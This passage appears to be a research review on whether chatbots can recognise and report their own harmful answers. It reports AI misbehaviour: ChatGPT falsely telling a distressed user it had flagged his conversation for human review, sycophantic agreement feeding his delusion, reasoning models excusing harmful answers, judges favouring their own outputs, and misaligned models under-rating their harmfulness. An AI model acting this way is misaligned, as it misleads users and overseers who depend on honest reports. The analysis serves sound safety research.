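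Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful and a service checks 100,000 replies with Llama 2. Of the 100 harmful replies, each method catches 90. Of the 99,900 harmless ones, the question flags about 24,800 and repetition flags about 2,000. So only about 0.4% of the replies flagged by the question are harmful, compared with about 4% of those flagged by repetition.

In the experiment, about 97% of PARDEN's alarms were genuine because nearly half of the replies were harmful. The judge is equally good in both cases, and only the proportion of harmful replies differs. For at least half of the alarms to be genuine when one reply in 1,000 is harmful, the judge could flag no more than one in about 1,100 harmless replies.

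The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. OpenAI found three failures among 325 replies to GAO's investigators. If a service produced harmful replies at that rate, nearly 30% of PARDEN's alarms would be genuine. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be genuine when something else in the conversation is already suspicious.

False alarms don't all affect the user equally. When PARDEN raises one, the user receives the model's repetition instead of the original answer. If the model refused to repeat a harmless answer, the user loses it, but if the model only made small errors in copying, the user gets almost the same answer and may never notice. The published false alarm rate counts both cases.

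### The gap in newer models

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, measured the gap between how often models recognise harmful prompts and how often they answer them safely. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on 500 jailbreak prompts generated with an automated single-message method. Each model answered the prompts normally and, separately, said whether each prompt was harmful. Almost all of the models recognised far more prompts as harmful than they answered safely. Qwen2.5 72B recognised every prompt as harmful but gave a safe answer to only 21% of them.

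Qwen2.5 72B's perfect score doesn't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because all 500 prompts were harmful. The model might have flagged anything that looked like a jailbreak. The models were also judging requests, whereas *LLM Self Defense* and PARDEN had models judge replies. These are different tasks, since a plainly malicious request can get a useless answer and an innocent-looking one can get a dangerous answer.

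For a second experiment, with four jailbreak methods and two smaller models, Ding and colleagues report how often recognition and behaviour disagreed in each direction. These rates and the attack success rates are enough to calculate how often each of the four possible outcomes occurred.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the harm, safe answer | 51% | 13% |
| Recognised the harm, harmful answer | 21% | 62% |
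| Missed the harm, safe answer | 15% | 6% |
| Missed the harm, harmful answer | 13% | 19% |

Qwen2.5 7B recognised 75% of the requests as harmful and answered 19% safely, a gap of 56 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 72% and answered 66% safely, a gap of 6 points. Ding and colleagues report a "safety gap" of 36% for Llama because their measure adds disagreements in both directions, including cases where the model answered safely without recognising that the request was harmful.

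The gap can also reverse, so that a model behaves safely more often than it recognises harmful requests. When the researchers surrounded each request with reminders to behave safely, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 89% of the time but recognised only 64% of the requests as harmful. So a model may refuse, deflect or misunderstand a request without being able to label it as harmful when asked. The researchers mainly wanted to train models until recognition and behaviour agreed, and after training the two almost always did.

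The wording of the question also matters. *Prefix Probing* (2025), which proposes a similar comparison between what a model recognises and what it writes, uses a direct question to estimate the upper limit of a model's ability to detect harm. PARDEN gives some reason to doubt that a direct question reaches that limit, because Llama 2's refusals to repeat a text were a better sign of harm than its answers to questions about the text.

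### Whether writing and recognising harm use the same parameters

These experiments show that a model can recognise text as harmful and still write it, but they don't show why. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for an explanation by removing some of the model's parameters and testing what it could still do. Neurologists use similar reasoning when a patient with a brain injury loses one ability but keeps a closely related one.

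They first collected harmful replies from a jailbroken version of each model. For every parameter $W$, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is high when the model finds the harmful reply unlikely:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx-W\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

A large positive change means the parameter helps the model write the harmful reply. The researchers removed the parameters with the largest changes, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

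After the removal, the models produced far less harmful content under every jailbreak tested, while most of their other abilities were largely intact. They could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what made a request dangerous. Orgad and colleagues repeated the procedure for refusing, explaining and detecting harm, and found that these three abilities and the ability to produce harmful content depended on largely different parameters. Removing the parameters for refusal left the ability to write harmful replies in place, and vice versa.

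The altered models often refused to answer even when asked only whether a request was harmful. The researchers had to write the start of the models' replies to find out that they could still make this judgement. The altered models were also more cautious in general and refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

Detection and refusal seem to depend on different parameters, so a jailbreak could suppress refusal but leave intact the detection a model would need to recognise its own harmful reply afterwards. But the study didn't test this sequence. It removed parameters from the models, whereas a conversation changes no parameters. The study also claims only that the removed parameters are necessary for writing harmful content, since a model reduced to those parameters alone doesn't work.

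### Models as their own guards

Companies can also buy or download guard models, which are built to detect harmful text, instead of relying on a chatbot to judge itself. Abdelnasser and colleagues compared the two approaches in Arabic. They gave three Arabic models the same prompt and had them sort replies into refusals, safe replies, unsafe replies and "controversial" replies, whose harm depends on the context. They also tested three guard models. Overall, they concluded that robust protection requires specialised safeguards.

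The dedicated guards varied widely in accuracy. Two experts labelled 1,440 replies, and a third settled disagreements. Qwen3Guard matched the final labels 84.7% of the time, about as often as the two experts had agreed with each other (85.8%). Llama Guard 4 matched them 65.3% of the time and PolyGuard 59.0%. PolyGuard flagged only 6.7% of the unsafe replies, so its score was barely above the roughly 57.6% that a guard would get by labelling every reply safe. A majority vote among the three guards reached 67.8%, well below Qwen3Guard alone, since the two weaker guards could outvote it.

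A chatbot might therefore be a better guard than one dedicated model but worse than another. The comparison also depends on how researchers treat controversial replies. Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8% of the replies from Karnak, the most compliant of the three Arabic models, if controversial replies counted as unsafe and 9.1% if they didn't. A chatbot asked for a plain yes or no has to decide for itself how to count such replies, and its answer doesn't show which choice it made.

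### Judging a whole conversation

None of these experiments has a model judge its own replies in a multi-turn jailbreak. *LLM Self Defense* and PARDEN use single replies without the conversation, *SDGO* uses single requests, and the Arabic prompts are also single messages. Their results may not apply to multi-turn jailbreaks, where several replies that are acceptable individually may be harmful together.

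PARDEN's mistakes already show this problem. Many of the replies it missed, such as fake product reviews, were harmful only in their purpose. A model asked to repeat a favourable review has no reason to refuse. Checking every reply separately also creates more chances for error. If PARDEN flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations.

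A judge should catch more harmful answers by reading the whole conversation rather than only the last reply, if two findings hold up. Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful conversations stood out best in the representations they studied when the full history was included. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the replies alone looked increasingly harmless.

Researchers could test this with transcripts that people have already graded. They would ask the target model whether the final reply is harmful in three ways: in a fresh session with only the reply, in a fresh session with the whole transcript, and as the next question in the original session. Repeating the test on harmless conversations of the same length and on the same topics would give the false alarm rate. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much the context helps, and comparing the last two would show how much it matters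 that the model is still in the original session.

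## When does a model's judgement of its own answers fail?

A model that can recognise harmful text may still misjudge its own answer. It may be too lenient because the text is presented as its own, or accept the same false claim that led it to comply. It may also detect the harm and answer anyway, or give whatever verdict the user seems to want. Researchers have good measurements of leniency and of models answering despite detecting harm, but much less evidence about the effects of false claims and pressure from users.

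### Leniency towards its own text

Developers often use language models to grade answers, and the models tend to favour their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied this self-preference, in which a model rates its own outputs above other texts that people consider equally good. All three models they tested could tell their own texts from others more than half the time. When further training made the models better or worse at this, their self-preference rose or fell roughly in proportion, which suggests that they favoured a text because they recognised it.

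Later studies found simpler explanations for much of models' preference for their own answers. One is that a strong model's answers may deserve the higher grades it gives them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also criticizes experiments that took judges and writers from the same pool of models, because each judge then compared its own answers with those of a different set of models.

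Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified another problem. A model that can't solve a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers to it is right. Its vote is then partly a guess, and some guesses will go to its own wrong answer. To measure the guessing, they swapped the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question:

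$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the same better one. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four well-known experiments this way with 16 models. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a reading test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, and other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more.

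Some bias remained, and in at least one model family, larger models had more of it. On a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no such bias, while those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters favoured their own inferior answers by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. One family isn't enough to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect self-preference to disappear as models improve.

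In these experiments the judge chose between two texts without being told who wrote them. By contrast, when a chatbot assesses its last answer, the transcript presents that answer as the chatbot's own turn. Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias, which concerns this case.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for software problems and rated them, and each project's tests determined which patches worked. The ratings separated working from broken patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user message in a new session, 0.92 when it appeared as GPT-5's previous turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in the same reply. Given one working and one broken patch, GPT-5 would therefore rank them wrongly about 1 time in 100 in a new session and 11 times in 100 in the same reply. Compared with the new session, ratings rose most for broken patches.

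Neither authorship nor position was enough by itself to cause this. GPT-5 judged patches well in a new session even though it had written them. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own work. In a separate test with insecure patches, telling a model in a new session that it had written the patch typically changed its average rating by no more than half a point out of ten.

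An answer's position in the transcript may matter more for judgements of harm than for judgements of code. In scenarios with phishing emails and other risky computer use, models rated actions as safer when the transcript presented the actions as the models' own, even though the models hadn't chosen them. Models also rated identical essays on ethical questions as less harmful when the essays appeared to be their own, especially in a previous turn. Of the material in the study, these essays are the most similar to a chatbot's harmful answers.

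Some individual ratings reversed completely. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new session, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in which the model rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer made no consistent difference.

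Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a clearer effect of stated authorship. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections, which contained no writing style for them to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between them. Self-preference returned when the selections were labelled. They averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when they were credited to another language model, regardless of which model had made them.

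The apparent conflict with Khullar and colleagues is mostly a difference of emphasis. Both teams found that a statement of authorship has a small effect. A shift of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues also found that position can have a much larger effect. A label probably also affects judgements of story ingredients, which are a matter of taste, more than judgements of insecure code.

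Leniency is the easiest of these failures to avoid, because a developer can move the transcript and the item into a new context before asking for a judgement. Some developers may prefer to ask a follow-up question in the same session, which is simpler and takes less computation because the model can reuse its earlier work. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long conversations or jailbroken answers, so the bias after a multi-turn jailbreak could be larger or smaller than these figures.

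### Believing the same false claim

When a model reviews its answer in a new session, the answer no longer appears to be its own, but the model is still the same. If a user's false explanation made a request seem legitimate when the model answered, the same explanation may make the answer seem legitimate when the model reviews it. The model also has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote the answer.

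How much of the user's framing reaches the judge depends on the arrangement:

| Where the model judges | What it reads | What may mislead it | Harm spread over several replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The conversation, as far as the application still sends it | The user's framing and leniency towards its own turns | Visible |
| Fresh session with the transcript | The conversation, as text from a user | The user's framing | Visible |
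| Fresh session with the answer alone | One reply | Missing context | Hidden |

The last column covers replies that are harmful only in combination. The judge's score for each reply, $J(r_i,T)$, may be below the threshold $\tau$ while its score for all the replies together, $J(r_1,\dots,r_t,T)$, is at or above $\tau$.

Suppose a chatbot should not reveal who wrote an anonymous complaint in a town of 50,000 people. One reply mentions the writer's year of birth, which one resident in 80 shares. A later reply mentions the writer's occupation, which one in 500 shares. The year fits 625 residents and the occupation fits 100, but if the two are independent, only about one resident fits both ($50{,}000/(80\times500)=1.25$). A judge that reads only the later reply can't detect that the two replies together identify the writer.

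Giving the model the transcript in a fresh session avoids this and also removes the sign that it wrote the answers. But the judge still reads everything the user wrote to make the request look acceptable. A developer could instead submit all the model's replies together without the user's messages. The judge would then see both details about the complainant without the user's persuasion, but it would miss any message in which the user revealed a harmful aim, which is sometimes the only sign that an answer is dangerous.

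The available experiments on how context affects a model's judgement use mistakes in ordinary work, not harmful text. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song had a model look for 150 known errors in 30 pieces of work, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new session that contained only the work. Based on the first run, the original report found that the model did better in the new session, and attributed the gain to removing a context that encourages the model to defend its output.

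The new session's advantage nearly disappeared in a later analysis of the data, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). The new session had an F1 score of 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.26$). F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model finds.

Both scores are low. In the original session, only about 26% of the errors the model reported were real, which together with the F1 score implies that it found roughly 28% of the real errors. Starting a new session hardly helped, so the model probably couldn't detect most of the remaining errors in either session. Either a blind spot shared by both sessions or errors that are hard to find would explain this result.

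Song also had a reviewer in another session read the original request along with the work. This reviewer scored 23.8%, lower than the reviewer in the original session. The request may have misled it, which would support judging the answer alone. But the two reviews were also in different languages, and Song didn't test whether the difference was more than chance.

The best argument for keeping the transcript is that it contains evidence of the deception as well as the deception itself, which fits what Husieva and Alvarez found about full histories. A judge also has no request to fulfil, so it may be less likely to accept a convenient explanation.

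Using a different model as the judge should help when the first model lacks relevant knowledge, but the judge can still accept the first model's justifications for complying. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports that sentences one model generated to justify its own compliance can jailbreak other models too. Developers should therefore be careful about showing a judge the answering model's reasoning, even though that reasoning may also reveal that the model detected the harm.

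### Noticing the harm and answering anyway

Yong and Bach studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In self-jailbreaking, such a model uses this reasoning to get around its own safeguards, even though the user has not attempted a jailbreak. One model wrote that credit card theft is a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested this.

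The reasoning models began as ordinary chatbots with safety training, and their developers then trained them further on mathematics, science or code. Yong and Bach tested both versions on the StrongREJECT prompts without any jailbreak. The original chatbots gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so between 60% and 95% of the time. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was only 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these rates include some mildly harmful answers, but it applied to both versions.

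The reasoning models could still recognise the harm. In a separate labelling test, which again included no harmless prompts, they classified 95 to 99% of the prompts as unsafe. They also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their written reasoning in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses led the model to comply or only accompanied a decision it had already reached. They stopped the reasoning at an excuse and regenerated that sentence until it no longer contained one. They then measured how far each version moved the model's internal representation along a compliance direction and a perceived-harm direction. Across 102 cases, the excuses raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1. When they pushed the representation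 back towards perceived harm just after an excuse, the model refused more often.

So a model may recognise harm at first and then weaken that recognition through its own reasoning. When the model is asked to label its answer in a new session, it doesn't see the reasoning that excused the harm, which may be why it labels the answer correctly. The same could happen within a session if the application drops the reasoning between turns, but Yong and Bach didn't test this.

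Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much higher shares in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. One model checked whether the reasoning had identified a risk, and another checked whether the answer was harmful. Self-jailbreaking accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed and for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's.

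Much of the disagreement probably comes from differing definitions. Mao and colleagues include cases in which the model treats a harmful answer as acceptable if it comes with a warning. This was the most common type in all five models they compared, at 57 to 59% of cases. Without these cases, DeepSeek-R1's share would fall from 93.7% to about 40%, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

*Prefix Probing* reports a figure that looks far more reassuring, with models recognising the harm and still giving a harmful answer for about 5% of harmful prompts. The paper first asked models whether harmful prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset were unsafe, then submitted the same prompts as ordinary requests and graded the answers separately.

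That 5% is a share of all harmful prompts, while Mao and colleagues report a share of unsafe answers. Suppose a model answers 6 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and had recognised the harm in 5 of those 6. The same behaviour is then 5% by the first measure and 83% by the second.

Jailbreaks also make a large difference. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the two models for which *Prefix Probing* shows this result, recognised every jailbreak prompt in the experiments by Ding and colleagues but seldom answered safely. The prompts and grading differed between the two studies, but hardly enough to explain such a gap. For this model, recognition seems to govern behaviour fairly well on plain requests but poorly on requests designed to get past refusals.

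Both teams that studied self-jailbreaking found that training can repair much of the damage. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science examples used to train one model. The model then refused more than 95% of requests in safety tests and kept its reasoning ability. Excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of its safe answers, so the training mostly kept the excuses from leading to harmful answers.

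Mao and colleagues had the model rewrite the faulty part of its reasoning, then trained it on the corrected version. For Qwen3-32B, the average attack success rate over five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while the average score on four reasoning tests fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. One automated jailbreak method still succeeded 17% of the time, down from 80%.

### Agreeing with the user

Users who ask a chatbot about its last answer often reveal their opinion of that answer. They may ask whether it was dangerous, or ask the chatbot to confirm that it was fine. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues described sycophancy, the tendency of models to cater to users' beliefs. If sycophancy extends to models' judgements of their own answers, a chatbot will call an answer harmful when the user seems worried and defend the same answer when the user seems satisfied.

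None of the experiments above varied what the user seemed to want, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from Yong and Bach. To find the direction for perceived harm, they used system prompts that steered a model towards labelling requests as safe or unsafe, and kept the replies that complied. An application's instructions can therefore change a model's label, but a direct instruction is stronger than a user's hint and may have a different effect.

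Asking a model again can also change its verdict. When Song had a model review its work a second time in the same session, the share of reported errors that were real fell from 26.2% to 21.0%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes a related study in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62%. Song attributes this to the model trying harder by adding noise. A second request may also imply that the user expects more errors, and the model may report more to meet that expectation.

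Some changes in wording have little effect on a model's ratings. Khullar and colleagues tried several phrasings in new sessions, including requests to judge fairly or objectively, and the ratings changed little. But those phrasings were requests for accuracy and didn't favour a particular verdict.

Pressuring a model with an accusing question can make its judgement of its own answers nearly useless, even if it flags more of the harmful ones, because false alarms may rise faster. Suppose one answer in five is harmful. If a neutral question leads the model to flag 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, a flagged answer has a 69% chance of being harmful. If an accusing question raises these rates to 98% and 70%, a flagged answer has only a 26% chance of being harmful, little more than the 20% chance for any answer.

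When a chatbot admits in a transcript that it gave a dangerous answer, it may likewise have recognized the danger or only agreed with the user. A tester could separate the two by asking about the same answer in two new sessions, implying in one that it was fine and in the other that it was dangerous, and then doing the same with harmless answers. An automated check has an advantage because it can use the same neutral question every time, with no annoyed or anxious user to influence the model's reply.

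### How misaligned models describe themselves

A developer could also ask a model to describe its general behaviour rather than judge a particular answer. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such descriptions are accurate. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples of one narrow kind makes a model harmful in many other ways.

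The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the effect of this training by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models responded ten times to each of 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the researchers counted only the most harmful reply to each prompt.

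The models also had to classify themselves as, for example, good or evil, or harmless or harmful, by choosing a word, giving a number or picking a point on a rating scale. In a fourth version, they answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. None of the questions included examples of the models' harmful replies.

| | Measured harmfulness (0–1) | Self-rated harmfulness (0–1) |
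|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After corrected trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored 0.07 for measured harmfulness and rated themselves significantly less harmful than the misaligned models rated themselves. Across all 15 versions, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, which is good evidence that the self-ratings contain information about how harmful a model is. A developer who had accidentally made a model much more harmful might find out by asking the model to rate itself.

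But much of the correlation comes from the large contrast between the original and misaligned models. The self-ratings were less reliable after the corrective training. Models trained on corrected trivia rated themselves as less harmful than those trained on secure code, although they were considerably more harmful. The two smaller trivia models account for most of this mismatch. Their measured harmfulness fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56 on average, but their self-ratings dropped as if the corrective training had worked. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have released models that were still harmful.

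The results also don't show that the models can inspect their own behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training may teach a model to describe itself as misaligned, just as it teaches the model to give harmful replies. The model's self-description and behaviour would then change together without either depending on the other. The smaller trivia models fit this explanation, since the corrective training changed how they described themselves much more than how they behaved. The ratings also varied with the format of the question, and a deceptive model could give its developers false ratings.

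Such descriptions have a more basic limitation for a jailbroken chatbot, because a jailbreak doesn't change the model's parameters as the experiment did. In a new session, the chatbot is the same model as before the jailbreak, so its description of itself can't reflect what it wrote in the jailbroken session. In the original session, it could describe the failure, but any other model could do the same by reading the transcript.

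## What is a safety warning written by the model worth?

A chatbot's safety warning can protect a reader who means no harm and sees it before acting. It does almost nothing to stop someone who set out to get the answer, because they already have it. A warning is also only text, so it isn't evidence that the system has done anything else. In May 2025, ChatGPT repeatedly assured a distressed user that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, although it had no way to do so.

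### Four kinds of safety message

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that the mushrooms in a photo are edible. It could write four different safety messages about that answer.

| Message | Who reads it, and when | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer in the answer, such as "I can't identify mushrooms reliably" | The user, together with the answer | The meal, if the user notices the disclaimer and takes it seriously |
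| A warning on request | A user who already had enough doubt to ask | The meal, if the user asks before dinner |
| An unprompted retraction | The user, if the conversation is still going | The meal, even for a user who had no doubts |
| A claim to have reported the answer | The user, and the company only if software sends a report | Nothing by itself |

An unprompted retraction may be the most valuable kind of warning to an honest user, because it can reach people who wouldn't have thought to ask. But a model writes only when the application runs it, usually in response to a new message. A user who reads the answer and starts cooking without sending another message won't see a retraction.

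For a user who wanted to poison a guest, the same retraction would instead confirm that the mushrooms are toxic. Most jailbroken answers are less extreme, but the warning still comes too late. GAO's investigators had read the attack information before any platform removed text or suspended an account.

A retraction stays in the transcript, so it might still make the next harmful answer less likely. Li and colleagues found that retrying in sessions full of refusals gained little, but those sessions contained no retractions, so the effect of a retraction remains a guess.

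### How graders score a harmful answer with a warning

In StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore disclaimers and warnings, except in creative writing, where they make the text less convincing. A harmful answer rated 4 out of 5 for both "specific" and "convincing" therefore scores 0.75, with or without a warning.

If the answer is a fake news story, a line calling it fiction might lower the rating for "convincing" from 4 to 2 and the score to 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successful jailbreaks, so they would not count this story. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a safety failure and 0.5 or more as a severe one, so the same story would be a severe failure. The exception for creative writing is rather generous to the model, since a user can delete the line before publishing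 the story.

The judge is more likely to misjudge whether the model refused when the answer is hedged. A reply may open by advising strongly against the plan and then give the details. If the judge takes the opening for a refusal, the score drops from 0.75 to 0, although the user has received the same information. Souly and colleagues set the score to zero after every refusal because a reply that answers some irrelevant question can still look specific and convincing. This is a good reason, but the rule makes the grade of a hedged answer depend on one yes-or-no decision.

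The way the team chose the judge's ratings gives a little evidence that warnings don't matter much to people who grade for harm. Early versions of the judge rated ten qualities of a reply, including how discouraging it was. The team kept the two that best predicted the team's own scores, and discouragement wasn't one of them. But it based this choice on only 15 prompts.

In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt at the harmful request as a success, so an answer should still count if it includes a warning. This is clearest for copyrighted text, because the protected passage is either in the output or not, whatever the model writes around it.

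Separating the questions seems to help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders with human labels. StrongREJECT and a method that breaks each request into smaller criteria agreed with people better than graders that give one overall verdict. HarmBench's trained classifier also did well. The comparison covered jailbreak replies in general, but I expect the benefit to be particularly large for hedged replies, where a single verdict can easily confuse the caution with the content.

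Another reason to give no credit for warnings is that a developer could otherwise lower a model's attack success rate by training it to add a one-sentence warning. Mao and colleagues found that reasoning models already use warnings to excuse harmful answers.

### How often models add disclaimers

The best available counts of safety warnings come from medicine, where users mostly ask in good faith. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models the same 500 patient questions, three times each. They looked for explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and that its answer does not replace professional advice.

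| Models released in | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The researchers tested all the models in the same weeks of early 2025, so the decline is a difference between generations of models. They report a statistically significant fall of 8.1 percentage points a year, but the four yearly averages are enough to reproduce that trend line, and the first average comes from only one model.

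The decline was also less steady than the averages suggest. If the nine models from 2024 count equally, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 6.4 percentage points of that year's 7.5% average, and the other eight averaged about 1.3%. Most companies had nearly stopped adding these disclaimers by 2024. The newest models in the study are well over a year old, so current rates may be different.

Even if the rate is low, the answers may have urged caution. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, because it doesn't state the model's limits. That suits their question, but a patient may well benefit more from "see a doctor today" than from "I am an AI".

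They also tested how models interpret medical images, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammogram answers, 68.8% of chest X-ray answers and 26.0% of skin image answers. The three other 2025 models were at or near zero, so an equally weighted average of the four is roughly 10%. The fall for written questions is better supported.

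Disclaimers didn't reliably appear where a mistake would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but to 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. With images, however, models added more disclaimers to high-risk cases than to low-risk ones.

### Do disclaimers change what readers do?

Sharma and colleagues recommend disclaimers in every medical answer. But they counted disclaimers without showing the answers to readers, so they can't tell whether a disclaimer changes what a patient believes or does.

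How much a disclaimer helps depends on how many answers carry one and how many readers heed it. Suppose 1,000 people receive a wrong answer and 400 of them would act on it. If 1% of answers carry a disclaimer, only about four of those 400 will see one, so even a very persuasive disclaimer can hardly help. If every answer carries one and a tenth of readers heed it, 40 of the 400 are stopped and 360 still act on the answer.

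A disclaimer on every answer also doesn't help readers decide which answers to distrust. Sharma and colleagues partly address this by asking for disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the case. Those would be more informative if the model can recognise a serious case.

To measure the effect of a warning, researchers could give readers the same wrong answer with no warning, a general disclaimer or a specific warning, and count how many act on it. They would have to repeat this with correct answers, since a warning that makes people ignore good advice also does harm. A realistic test for chatbots would put the answer at the end of a long conversation, when the user has had hours to start trusting the model.

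### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The transcript is more than a million words long. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks stopped believing this with help from Google's Gemini, a different model in a separate conversation.

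Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for about four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Near the end, Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to know about this immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*).

Brooks was sceptical and asked if this was true. ChatGPT answered that his expressions of distress automatically triggered a critical moderation flag, and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status, and it wrote that the session had produced several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

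OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. The claim about manual flags was therefore false. The claim about automatic flags could have been true, but only by coincidence.

Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed the bot was lying. Adler's own account of the email establishes only that ChatGPT lacked these functions. I think this narrower claim is safer, because lying requires an intention to deceive, which nobody can establish from a transcript.

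The false claims were convincing even to an expert. Adler told Nolan that he knew how these systems worked, but began to wonder whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left, so he asked OpenAI. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team only after he realised ChatGPT wasn't going to help him. A less sceptical user might have waited for a review that nobody had ordered. In this respect a false report is worse than no message, because it can stop someone from making a real report.

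Adler mentions another user in crisis who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler suggests that companies give the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly test whether it describes them honestly. This seems feasible, because a tester can check the model's descriptions against what the product does.

### What OpenAI's classifiers flagged

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers for studying users' emotional well-being. Adler ran some of them on Brooks's conversation after it ended. In one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed the user's uniqueness (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

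These percentages need a baseline from ordinary chats. If the same classifiers also find unwavering agreement in half of all friendly chats about holiday plans, 85% is less striking. The classifiers also measure flattery and agreement, not the dangerous instructions that jailbreak graders look for.

It isn't clear that OpenAI was running the classifiers in May. Zeff notes that the company had called the project a first step but hadn't committed to using the tools in its products. Landymore infers in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI either wasn't using them or hadn't said so. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety process.

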